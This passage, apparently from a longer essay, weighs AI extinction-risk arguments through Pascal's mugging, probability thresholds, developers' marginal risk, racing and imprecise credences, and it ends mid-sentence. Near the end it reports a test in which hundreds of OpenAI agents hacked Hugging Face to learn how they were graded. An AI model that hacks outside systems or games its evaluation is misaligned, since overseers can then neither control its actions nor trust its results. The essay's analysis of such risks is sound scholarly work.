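A person can avoid fanaticism by holding that value is bounded. For harms, this means that beyond some point further deaths add less and less to how bad an outcome is, and the total never passes a certain limit. As an illustration, let the badness of *n* deaths, measured in single deaths, be

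*b*(*n*) = *n*/(1 + *n*/*k*),

where *k* is 1 billion. One death then counts as almost exactly 1, a billion deaths count as 500 million, and no disaster of any size can count as more than a billion. The table compares this rule with ordinary addition, both for people alive now and for Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives.

| Credence | 8.2 billion lives, added up | 8.2 billion lives, bounded | 10¹⁶ lives, added up | 10¹⁶ lives, bounded |
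|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 8.9 million | 100 trillion | 10 million |
| 0.38% | 31 million | 3.4 million | 38 trillion | 3.8 million |
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 89,000 | 1 trillion | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | under a millionth | under a millionth | 1 | under a millionth |

The limit stops the mugger from making up for a tiny probability by adding victims. It also makes future generations almost irrelevant to the sum. But the sceptic still faces a large expected harm at every credence she is likely to hold. The limit would have to be about 100 deaths to make a 1 percent risk of extinction no worse than one certain death, and then no disaster in history could have been more than 100 times as bad as a single death.

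Even a generous limit has unpleasant results. With the limit in the table, losing a billion lives for certain counts as 500 million, while an even chance of losing everyone counts as 446 million. A planner following this rule would therefore accept an even chance of human extinction to avoid a billion certain deaths, although that gamble kills 4.1 billion people on average. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of risk-seeking an especially implausible feature of timidity about harms. They also doubt that additional suffering matters less as the total grows.

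The rule also has a version of the Egyptian problem. If an earlier disaster had already killed a billion people, saving one more person would be worth only a quarter as much as before. Yet the earlier deaths seem irrelevant to how much it matters to save someone from a second disaster.

### Ignoring small probabilities

The more popular way out is a *discounting threshold*, a probability below which we ignore an outcome however good or bad it is, but it is difficult to say where the threshold lies. In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview, the philosopher Petra Kosonen reports three proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, and reasonable people ignore it. Condorcet, with a similar justification, arrived at 1 in 144,768. Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks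 people may reasonably differ. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a survey of possible cut-offs, adds the philosopher Christian Tarsney's suggestion of about 1 in a billion for practical purposes. Tarsney argues instead from our uncertainty about how much value the world already contains, which is so great that an extremely unlikely payoff can be negligible beside it. In that case we may ignore the payoff but don't have to.

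The next table shows how many times larger than each threshold the sceptic's credences are.

| Threshold | At 1% | At 0.38% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 38 | 1 |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | 1,400 | 550 | 14 |
| Tarsney, about 1 in a billion | 10 million | 3.8 million | 100,000 |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | 20 trillion | 7.6 trillion | 200 billion |

A person who puts the risk at 1 percent or 0.38 percent can't dismiss it under any of these rules. Buffon's threshold is exactly 0.01 percent. Someone whose credence is a little lower, as news reports say LeCun's is, could ignore the risk under Buffon's rule but not under any of the others.

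Buffon's reason is not a good one for the sceptic, though. A man of 56 ignores the chance of dying today partly because he can do little about it before tonight. A 1-in-10,000 chance every day adds up to about 3.6 percent over a year, and many men his age respond to that yearly risk by making a will or buying life insurance. The sceptic's credence already covers the whole period to 2100. If she divided it into days, even a 1 percent risk would come to only about 1 in 2.7 million per day, below both eighteenth-century thresholds.

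A general weakness of probability thresholds is that dividing a risk finely enough puts every part of it below the threshold. The encyclopedia article *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1-in-100 risk per century is the same as a 1-in-5.2-billion risk per minute. Kosonen gives the example of a pandemic that ends civilization between one and two o'clock on the afternoon of 4 January 2055. The chance of that is tiny, as it is for every other hour, but she thinks it would be mad to ignore the total for that reason. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, likewise argues that ignoring improbable possibilities makes our decisions depend on how we happen to divide them up.

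A simple threshold can also make us indifferent between a free lottery ticket and nothing, because it treats a small enough chance of winning as no chance. More seriously, if the threshold is 0.01 percent, a developer forced to choose between a 0.0099 percent risk of killing everyone and a 0.0101 percent risk of breaking one person's finger would have to choose the first, because the threshold treats it as no risk.

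One more careful version is *tail discounting*, under which we line up the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore a thin slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem of the pandemic's hour, because it no longer matters how finely we divide outcomes that are equally bad. It also makes the rule much less useful to a sceptic about AI, because whether we ignore extinction now depends on the total probability of all outcomes at least that bad, whatever their cause. If engineered pandemics, nuclear war and the rest together have even a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, extinction lies well outside a slice of 0.01 percent, and AI's contribution counts in full. Kosonen makes the related point that if outcomes worse than extinction are likely enough, extinction won't be in the ignored slice at all.

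But tail discounting still has problems. Kosonen notes that a trader could get someone who follows it to pay for something she could have kept for free, and the choice between the broken finger and everyone's life is still a problem near the threshold. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities, even one whose threshold varies with context, leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

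Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* offers a better reason for ignoring some small probabilities: our evidence is often too coarse to tell them apart. Pascal has no evidence favouring one in 10 quadrillion over one in 10 quintillion. He picked a figure because the mugger asked for one. Hiller and Hasan suggest another reply, modelled on the objection to Pascal's wager that there are many possible gods. If we take the mugger seriously, we must also consider every other equally improbable way of gaining a vast reward, and some of them might require Pascal to keep his wallet.

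Neither reply much helps a sceptic who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent. She may not be able to defend her exact figure, but she probably doesn't think that one in 10 quintillion would fit the evidence just as well. Nor does she think extra testing is as likely to cause extinction as to prevent it.

### Small risks that people already guard against

The mugger's threats work only if the number of victims can grow without limit. A threat to people alive today can have at most 8.2 billion victims. If the chance of killing them all is one in 10 quadrillion, the expected number of deaths is less than a millionth. At $10 million a life, removing that risk is worth about $8 to the entire world, and removing a million such risks is worth about $8 million. Someone can therefore accept the expected-harm argument for present people and still throw away every letter about a demon.

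Everyone alive bears the same risk of extinction, so we can also estimate what removing it is worth to one person. Jones puts this at $100,000 for a 1 percent risk. With the same value of a life, it is $38,000 at 0.38 percent, $1,000 at 0.01 percent and $10 at one in a million. We would put the same value on removing any other risk of death of the same size.

People often take precautions against risks at the lower end of this range. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and engine failures now cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Yet airliners can fly on one engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures in simulators and plan for one before every take-off. Perhaps one building in a million collapses in a year, but we expect engineers to check their calculations. These risks are so low partly because of the precautions. Still, nobody thinks a pilot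 who has flown for 20 years without an engine failure is falling for Pascal's mugging when she prepares for one.

Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it difficult to reject mainstream work on extinction risk as a gamble on tiny probabilities without also rejecting seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* answers that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, but that it doesn't follow that we should make arbitrarily large sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something very large. That is right, as the example of an airline shows. If a flight with 150 passengers has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing, removing the risk is worth $1,500, or $10 per passenger. That would pay for some simulator training, but not for ejector seats. The analogy supports a developer's duty to take precautions in proportion to the risk, but not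 a duty to give up everything.

Physicists have faced a version of this question about extinction. Kent (2026), in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures*, recalls a dispute around 2000 over whether collider experiments might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that could set off a runaway reaction and destroy the Earth. One proposed upper bound on the probability was 2 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that this allowed for about 100,000 expected deaths among people then alive, which was hardly reassuring, and says that many colleagues resisted this elementary point. The bound is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so Buffon's would have let the physicists ignore the risk.

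The real probability may have been far below the upper bound. Kent doesn't want every new hypothesis about disaster to paralyse research. He thinks that before such a calculation sways us, we should at least be confident that the probability is no lower than some figure and the impact no greater than another, and we should have looked for rival hypotheses for which probability times impact is equally large. The demon fails the first test. AI does better, since even sceptical forecasters who had considered the subject for months gave a median probability of 0.38 percent.

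Häggström is more hesitant about such calculations than his taxi example might suggest. He works out that a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would kill 8,000 people on average, which he considers a great many deaths for a single product. He thinks this figure deserves serious weight, but he won't declare the release forbidden because of it alone, since philosophers have not settled how to handle very small probabilities of very large losses. He wouldn't object to a risk of 10⁻³⁰. He suspects that crossing a street is more likely than that to start a chain of events ending in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

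His hesitation seems reasonable at a probability of one in a million, less so at 0.01 percent, which is 100 times higher, and barely so at 1 percent. People can decide whether to board an aircraft with a 1 percent chance of crashing without a theory of tiny probabilities. The probabilities given for AI catastrophe are total risks, and the chance that one developer's precaution would prevent it is smaller.

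### When the argument relies on future people

The objection from fanaticism is much stronger when the case for precaution depends on an enormous number of people who might live later. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, even the probability that Pascal gives the mugger yields an expected loss of one life. Bostrom's larger estimates assume that our descendants settle other galaxies or live as computer programs. Häggström notes that on some of these estimates, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction means trillions of expected deaths, which would make it hard to justify even crossing the street. He now considers it impractical to bring future generations into the argument for action on AI, because the threat to people alive today is reason enough.

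Someone who discounts tiny probabilities could ignore the unlikely scenarios in which the future population is enormous. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, concludes that this doesn't defeat *longtermism*, the view that the far future matters most morally. She thinks the expected number of future people is large enough to support the view even without space settlement or digital minds. If she is right, a developer who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1 percent can't dismiss the claims of future generations by discounting tiny probabilities. The developer would need another defence, such as a limit on what morality can demand of the living.

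For a much firmer sceptic, the result depends heavily on which people the argument counts. Suppose her credence in extinction is one in a billion, well below LeCun's reported ceiling. If she counts only people now alive, the expected loss is about eight lives, and removing the whole risk would be worth $82 million. If she counts Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected loss is 10 million lives, worth $100 trillion. She can reasonably refuse to spend the world's annual income because of a probability she can barely distinguish from zero. But she would find it harder to justify skipping a $100,000 test that might remove a hundredth of the risk.

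## One developer's share of the risk

A developer may agree that a 1 percent chance of extinction is too large to ignore and still deny that she causes all of it. Most of the danger would remain if she stopped, so the relevant risk for her decision is the marginal risk, the part that depends on whether she goes ahead.

A small share of the total risk can still mean many expected deaths. Suppose the total risk is 1 percent and one company's restraint would lower it by a hundredth, to 0.99 percent. The difference is 1 in 10,000, or 820,000 expected deaths among 8.2 billion people. The table gives the expected deaths that restraint would prevent at other credences and for smaller shares.

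| Credence | Restraint removes a hundredth of the risk | A ten-thousandth | A millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820,000 | 8,200 | 82 |
| 0.38% | about 310,000 | about 3,100 | 31 |
| 0.01% | 8,200 | 82 | 0.8 |

A hundredth might be about right for a leading company and a millionth for one of its employees, but nobody has measured either.

She has to count benefits in the same way. If rivals would build nearly the same system anyway, they would also deliver nearly the same cures, so she can't weigh all the benefits of AI against a hundredth of its risk.

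### Why a high total is not enough

According to an argument posted online in April 2026, it is a mistake to dismiss work on AI safety as a Pascal's mugging, and also a mistake to answer that it can't be one because p(doom) is high. Even a very high p(doom) doesn't show that a particular person should devote her career to AI safety, because she also needs a reasonable chance of making a difference. In the argument's example, God will toss a coin at the end of time, sending everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in an alley offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but that is no reason to pay him, because he almost certainly can't affect the coin.

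The author thinks most people have a share of the risk, because the outcome is still unsettled and nearly everyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. The second reason seems weak to me, since billions of other people are equally close and influence fades at each step. But even an equal share of humanity's influence is worth something. If 8.2 billion people could together remove a 1 percent risk of extinction, and each contributed equally, one person's part would be worth a hundredth of a life, or $100,000 at $10 million a life.

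Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, considers a donor with $10,000. She assumes a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years, and that $1 billion of safety spending would remove a hundredth of that risk. The donor can then lower the probability by 1 in 10 billion. Counting only people alive now, the donation would save about 0.8 lives in expectation, while the same money spent on mosquito nets would save about 2.5. If the total risk were 1 percent, the safety donation would save about eight lives, more than the nets would.

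A donor who chooses mosquito nets hasn't put anyone in danger, but a developer who skips a precaution may have. The developer is also much better placed to affect the outcome than the victim of the man in the alley. Her company can do so by ordinary means, since it decides how to train and test its systems and when to release them.

### Small parts in large harms

Dividing the total risk by the number of companies doesn't measure how much difference one company makes. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* illustrates the problem with a hundred trapped miners, who can be raised by four people standing on a platform. A fifth person who joins them adds nothing, although an equal division would credit her with saving twenty miners. If she could save ten people somewhere else, she should go there. If only four people are available, all the miners die if anyone leaves. Each person should therefore stay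 even if she could save fifty people elsewhere, although an equal division would credit her with saving only 25 miners.

If four companies together create a 1 percent risk, one company's restraint might remove almost none of it, or all of it if the dangerous system depends on work by every company, so there is no reason to assign each company a quarter of the risk.

Parfit also rejects the idea that sufficiently small chances don't count. He cites an estimate that a single vote in a large, closely contested state has about a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding an American presidential election. There were 200 million Americans at the time, so a vote for the better candidate does more good than harm if her victory would benefit the average American by more than half the burden of voting.

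The comparison with voting has limits. Polls and past results help us estimate how close an election will be, but we have no similar record of companies preventing catastrophes by holding back. Some people also vote to keep democracy working, whether or not they expect to change the result.

Parfit's example of nuclear engineers is closer to AI. Suppose they ignore every chance of one in a million or less, and each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. With 100 reactors of 1,000 such components each, the chance of a catastrophe within ten days would be 63 percent.

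Parfit's treatment of effects too small to notice has drawn more criticism. He imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart, to be shared equally among a thousand thirsty men, so that each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees that we shouldn't ignore such effects but finds Parfit's three main arguments highly questionable. A developer's duty doesn't depend on those arguments, because although her chance of causing extinction is small, everyone would notice the effect.

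### When everyone ignores the same danger

A sceptic who ignores probabilities below some threshold may find that rule more useful here than against the total risk. The company in the example can remove a hundredth of a 1 percent risk, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, exactly Buffon's threshold. If the total risk is 0.38 percent, the same share is about 1 in 26,000, which is below the threshold.

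Kosonen objects that people who each ignore a small chance can together ignore a large one. Suppose an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth, and 100,000 crews can each fire a rocket with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of deflecting it. If they all fire, the chance of success is 99.3 percent. But if firing has even a small downside and each crew applies Buffon's threshold to its own rocket, nobody fires. Kosonen concludes that anyone who discounts small probabilities must also consider whether the group's combined chance is too large to ignore.

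Ignoring small differences can make a person's preferences circular, too. Kosonen imagines a donor who ignores probabilities below 2 percent and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 5 percent. She has three options:

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Other lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 5% | 2 |
| Pure safety work | 3% | 0 |
| Mixed programme | 4% | 1 |

She prefers pure safety work to the malaria charity, because a difference of two percentage points counts. She prefers the malaria charity to the mixed programme, because one point doesn't count and the charity saves an extra life. For the same reason, she prefers the mixed programme to pure safety work.

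One justification for thinking collectively is that everyone would be better off if people followed a rule of firing the rockets. Another is that one crew's decision may be evidence of what similar crews will decide. Kosonen admits that it is hard to say who belongs to the group, and odd for a crew's duty to depend on how many distant strangers face the same choice. These problems are smaller for AI companies, since few are at the frontier and they know their rivals.

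Adding up the chances also requires some independence. A million people who pay the same mugger have no better combined chance of a reward than one person does, because he either has magical powers or he doesn't. Safety research may be partly like this. A hundred teams working on different methods could have a much better chance of succeeding than one team, but if they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, they will probably all fail.

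Even the chance that a collective effort prevents catastrophe may be small. Kosonen's figures imply that $1 billion of safety spending lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which she considers a conservative estimate. That reduction is above Condorcet's threshold for negligible probabilities but below Buffon's, so someone who uses Buffon's could still ignore it.

### If someone else would build it anyway

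A developer has a stronger excuse for continuing if holding back would leave the world no safer, or make it more dangerous. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI development, but it did not propose to stop on its own. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation that is needed (Quartz, 2026). It also worried that an uncoordinated slowdown would let the "least cautious" developers catch up (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

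We can put this argument in numbers by supposing that only the first system of a certain kind matters. If our developer builds it, the risk of extinction is *r*. If she doesn't, a rival builds it with probability *q*, and that system carries a risk of *s*. Her restraint then reduces the risk by

*r* − *qs*.

The next table takes *r* to be 1 percent and shows how her restraint changes the expected number of deaths.

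| Chance that a rival builds it | Rival's system equally dangerous | 10% more dangerous | Twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 million fewer | 37 million fewer | no change |
| 90% | 8.2 million fewer | 820,000 fewer | 66 million more |
| 99% | 820,000 fewer | 7.3 million more | 80 million more |

If a rival is almost certain to step in and is even slightly less careful, a developer who cares about saving lives has good reason to build the system herself. This is the strongest form of the argument, but it is easy for developers to believe they are more careful than their rivals, and they can't all be right. Häggström recalls that OpenAI grew partly out of distrust of DeepMind, and that similar distrust of OpenAI led to Anthropic and xAI.

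The calculation also assumes that her system replaces the rival's. If both companies release systems with independent 1 percent risks, the total risk is 1.99 percent, and she could reduce it by 0.99 percentage points by not releasing hers. She can't justify adding that risk on the grounds that the rival's would exist anyway.

The rival's behaviour is not fixed either. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the common view that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, partly on the grounds that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players responded to their opponents' earlier choices, and that those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A simple game is limited evidence about companies, but it suggests that one developer's haste can make others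 less careful. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) similarly argues that companies might mistreat emulations of human brains for fear of losing a race, and that they would create that race if they all acted on the fear.

Building the system may be wrong even when holding back would not change the outcome. Parfit imagines two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either bullet would have killed him. Neither person makes a difference to whether the man dies, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither does wrong. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

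Parfit allows an exception. Suppose X has given me a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes. Y can save your life, but only in a way that also kills me immediately and painlessly. He thinks Y should do it, since I am about to die anyway and you will live. X alone is responsible for my death, because Y would not have killed me if X had not poisoned me.

A developer can defend building a safer system by saying she does so only because a dangerous one is otherwise inevitable. This defence fails if she would have built hers whatever her rivals did. To use it, she should be willing to stop when they do.

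### Duties that remain

The "someone else will build it" argument can therefore defeat a duty to abstain if a rival is very likely to build a similar system about as soon, the developer's system would replace the rival's without adding to the danger, and her restraint would not encourage others to hold back. It doesn't defeat a duty to try to change that situation. Parfit holds that a person who has done the best she can alone may still have failed to do what she ought, if she belongs to a group that could have achieved something better and she could have persuaded its members to do it.

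AI companies may have an opportunity to do this. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) notes that each company could in theory slow down at any time, but that the proposals depend on cooperation and, to some extent, on government regulation. When every company says it would slow down if the others did, none of them can assume that its rivals will keep rushing whatever it does.

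Coordination may need help from governments. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that antitrust law might prevent American companies from agreeing to a pause. That is a reason to ask for a lawful way to do it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

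A developer should also disclose evidence of danger. If she doesn't build a system, a rival may build it anyway, but the rival won't necessarily publish what she has found. Suppose disclosing a worrying test result has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to rules that remove a tenth of the total risk. At a credence of 1 percent, disclosure prevents 8,200 deaths in expectation, and at 0.01 percent it still prevents 82. She would have to withhold details that could help someone misuse the system, but she could give those to a regulator.

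In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith lists sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation among the useful things AI companies are well placed to do. Employees can make similar contributions. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. But he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on the company's overall effect, since one person's work can reduce the risk even if the company increases it. A person's work can also increase the risk at a company that reduces it overall, so having a good employer doesn't settle whether a particular job is justified.

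### How accepted risks add up

Even a small risk grows if developers keep taking it. If each release carries an independent risk *r*, the probability of extinction after *n* releases is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At 2 percent, Aaronson's Faust parameter, the total rises from 49.7 percent after 34 releases to 50.7 percent after 35.

| Risk per release | Total after 10 releases | Releases until extinction is more likely than not |
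|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 35 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 69 |
| 0.38% | 3.7% | 183 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 6,932 |

The releases of all companies count here, so a developer can't start again from zero because a competitor released the last system.

These figures assume that every release carries the same risk and that surviving one is no evidence about the next. Both assumptions could easily be wrong. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that every system of a certain kind is fatal, and that the first release would reveal it. The total risk stays at 2 percent however many systems follow. The risk could also change as AI becomes more capable. If it starts at 0.1 percent and doubles with each release, extinction becomes more likely than not by the tenth, but if it starts at 2 percent and halves each time, the total never reaches 4 percent.

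*On extinction risk over time and AI* argues that if we are ever willing to accept a risk of extinction, we will keep accepting more until we are almost certain to die out, so we must refuse from now on. The last case shows that this doesn't follow if the risks shrink fast enough. A commenter on the post adds that successful AI might protect humanity from later dangers, which would make building it different from taking another turn at Russian roulette. That is possible, but a developer who relies on it needs some reason to expect that her own system will bring such protection.

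A sceptic's credence in catastrophe covers every release up to 2100. If her credence is 1 percent and she expects a hundred equally risky releases, she must think each carries a risk of about 0.01 percent. If she thought each carried an independent risk of 1 percent, her total would be about 63 percent, which is too high for a sceptic.

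## Imprecise credences: acting when no single probability is justified

A sceptic may say that neither she nor anyone else has a credence that a given AI release will cause human extinction, because there are no past cases from which to estimate it. On this view, 1 percent and 0.01 percent are equally unfounded, and a developer cannot work out what she owes anyone by multiplying either figure by 8.2 billion people.

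### Objections to putting a number on the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed this objection in a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter in only three ways. She can count similar past events, as an insurer does when it prices a driver's risk from similar drivers' records. She can also deduce the probability from a theory, or offer her own judgment and point to her record of accurate forecasts.

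Astronomers combine the first two methods for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers have tried animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A forecaster's record doesn't help much either, because ordinary forecasts hardly test anyone's judgment of very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability 10,000 times too high. By their calculation, we would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each to show reliably that the first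 is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. We therefore can't use someone's success at predicting elections to decide whether to believe her when she puts the risk from AI at 1 percent.

They also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages an unsure forecaster to report the upper end of her range.

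Critics raised similar complaints in September 2026, after Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that combining many experts' hunches does not improve them. That is right if the experts share mistakes, since averaging only cancels errors in different directions. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who considers 10 percent "not unreasonable", admits that nobody really knows how to estimate it sensibly. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, adds that the estimate depends heavily on facts about viruses, nuclear weapons and the resilience of societies, which AI researchers have no special training to judge.

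Publishing a probability can mislead people even when its author is sincere. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, compares an AI researcher to a financial adviser who tells you that your portfolio has a 0.05 percent chance of going bust and later admits he was guessing. You would be angry, because you assumed he had calculated it. Valentine is writing about researchers who give alarming figures, but the adviser's figure was reassuring, and a developer who tells the public that the risk is 0.01 percent can mislead them in the same way.

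### What the critics recommend

These critics do not say that a developer may ignore the danger. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and thinks it reasonable to explain publicly how things could go wrong, as long as nobody attaches a made-up probability. In *The contagion of fear*, Cantrill (2026) demands extraordinary evidence from anyone who claims that AI may well kill everyone. That is a sensible standard for frightening the public, but we often take precautions on much weaker evidence than we would need to announce a danger. For example, a driver backing out of her driveway checks behind the car even when she has no evidence that a child is there.

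Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so officials who want to restrict AI must be able to justify their probabilities. Their essay, AI as Normal Technology, says that forecasts may still help companies and other private decision makers. A company that tests its own system for another month isn't restricting anybody else's freedom, though it may delay a product people want. If it releases the system instead, it exposes other people to whatever risk there is, and they could also ask the company to justify its probabilities.

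Their later work keeps this emphasis. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan say that restrictions based on anticipated harms are sometimes warranted but need a stronger justification than restrictions based on harms that have already happened. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps against biological attacks whether or not AI is involved. After hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during a test and hacked Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. It looks for a middle ground between the AI safety community, which largely treats such incidents as a crisis, and the cybersecurity community. The News International's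 *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026) reports that they did not respond directly to Hubinger's 10 percent. They recommended continued work on alignment, human oversight, better defences and plans for recovery.

Incidents like this one are evidence that AI systems can escape their developers' restrictions, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a system could kill everyone. Harford describes a project that tries to connect the two by having AI forecasters predict smaller disasters, from the loss of a thousand lives upwards, as well as the loss of a tenth of humanity. Since we can observe small disasters, we may eventually learn something from them about large ones.

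In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay asked why the policies shouldn't also have to be good if the risk is high. If nobody knows the probability, it could be higher than the published figures as well as lower. That suggests working with the whole range of probabilities that the evidence allows.

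### Ellsberg's urn

An *imprecise credence* is a state of opinion that we represent with a set of probabilities. We could represent the uncertainty of someone like Gowers with the set of all probabilities he is unwilling to rule out, without assuming that he favours one of them.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known reason to take such states seriously in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his example, an urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You will draw one ball, and you can choose to win $100 if it is red or $100 if it is black. Most people choose red. You are then offered a choice between $100 if the ball is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Most people choose black or yellow.

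No single set of probabilities makes both choices maximise the chance of winning. Someone who prefers red to black must think black less likely than 1/3. But yellow wins either bet in the second pair, so someone who prefers black or yellow must think black more likely than 1/3. Both choices make sense for someone who has no definite probability for black and dislikes having her chance of winning depend on how likely black is.

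| Ball that wins $100 | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

In each pair, people choose the bet whose odds they know.

To have an imprecise credence, a person must decline to combine competing estimates into a single probability, and not merely be unsure which estimate is right. Suppose a developer thinks the risk from AI is either 0.01 percent or 10 percent and considers each equally likely. Her credence is sharp, at the average of 5.005 percent. If she gave the higher figure only a 3 percent chance of being right, her credence would still be sharp, at about 0.31 percent.

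Someone might have a good reason to decline to give a single probability of AI catastrophe. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from AI and judged that in 82 percent of them, nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. The disagreements came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about what causes what. Estimates in the middle of the range may therefore be compromises between rival accounts of the future, and few people on either side would accept them as forecasts.

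We know that the chance of drawing a black ball from the urn is between 0 and 2/3 because we know how many balls are red. Nobody can set limits on the risk from AI with the same confidence, so a developer has to judge where the range begins and ends.

### Four ways to choose

Suppose her range runs from 0.01 percent, the ceiling that news reports attribute to LeCun, to 10 percent, roughly Hubinger's figure. She can launch her system now or delay it by about two months for a precaution that halves the risk of extinction. If we generously assume that the system would prevent every death from the day it launches, the delay results in 10 million deaths. Halving the risk saves 4.1 billion lives multiplied by the probability of extinction, or between 410,000 and 410 million expected lives.

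| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths if she launches now | Expected deaths if she delays | Net lives saved by delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 820,000 | 10.4 million | −9.6 million |
| 0.24% | 20 million | 20 million | about 0 |
| 1% | 82 million | 51 million | 31 million |
| 10% | 820 million | 420 million | 400 million |

With a sharp credence, she should delay if it is above about 0.24 percent and launch if it is below. With the whole range, she needs some other way to decide.

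Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed *maximin expected utility* in 1989. Under this rule, the developer calculates the expected value of each option at every probability in her range and chooses the option whose worst result is least bad. Both options do worst at 10 percent, where launching means 820 million expected deaths and delaying means 420 million, so she must delay. The rule also explains the usual choices with Ellsberg's urn, since the bets people prefer have the higher minimum chance of winning.

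Launching leaves the developer exposed to the full risk, whatever that is, so it isn't a safe option with a value of zero. She could easily misapply this rule by comparing delay's worst result in the last column of the table, a net loss of 9.6 million lives, with zero for launching.

Isaac Levi's rule of *E-admissibility*, from *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974), is more permissive. An option is admissible if at least one probability in the range makes it the best available. Launching is best below 0.24 percent and delaying is best above it, so she may do either. Levi allows people to use further tests to choose between admissible options. If she picked the one with the lower worst-case death toll, she would delay.

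Under *maximality*, an option is ruled out only if one alternative is better at every probability in the range. Neither launching nor delaying is better at every probability, so again she may choose either. Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are more than two options. Suppose a shorter test causes 6 million deaths and removes a quarter of the risk. It is better than the full delay if the probability of extinction is below about 0.2 percent, and better than launching if the probability is above about 0.29 percent. Maximality therefore permits the shorter test, but E-admissibility forbids it because it is never the best of the three options. E-admissibility seems to give the better answer here, since tossing a coin between launching and the full delay would be better than the shorter test. On average, the coin toss also removes a quarter of the risk, and it causes only 5 million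 deaths.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested mixing the best and worst cases. If *w* is the weight she gives to the worst case, each option's score in expected deaths is

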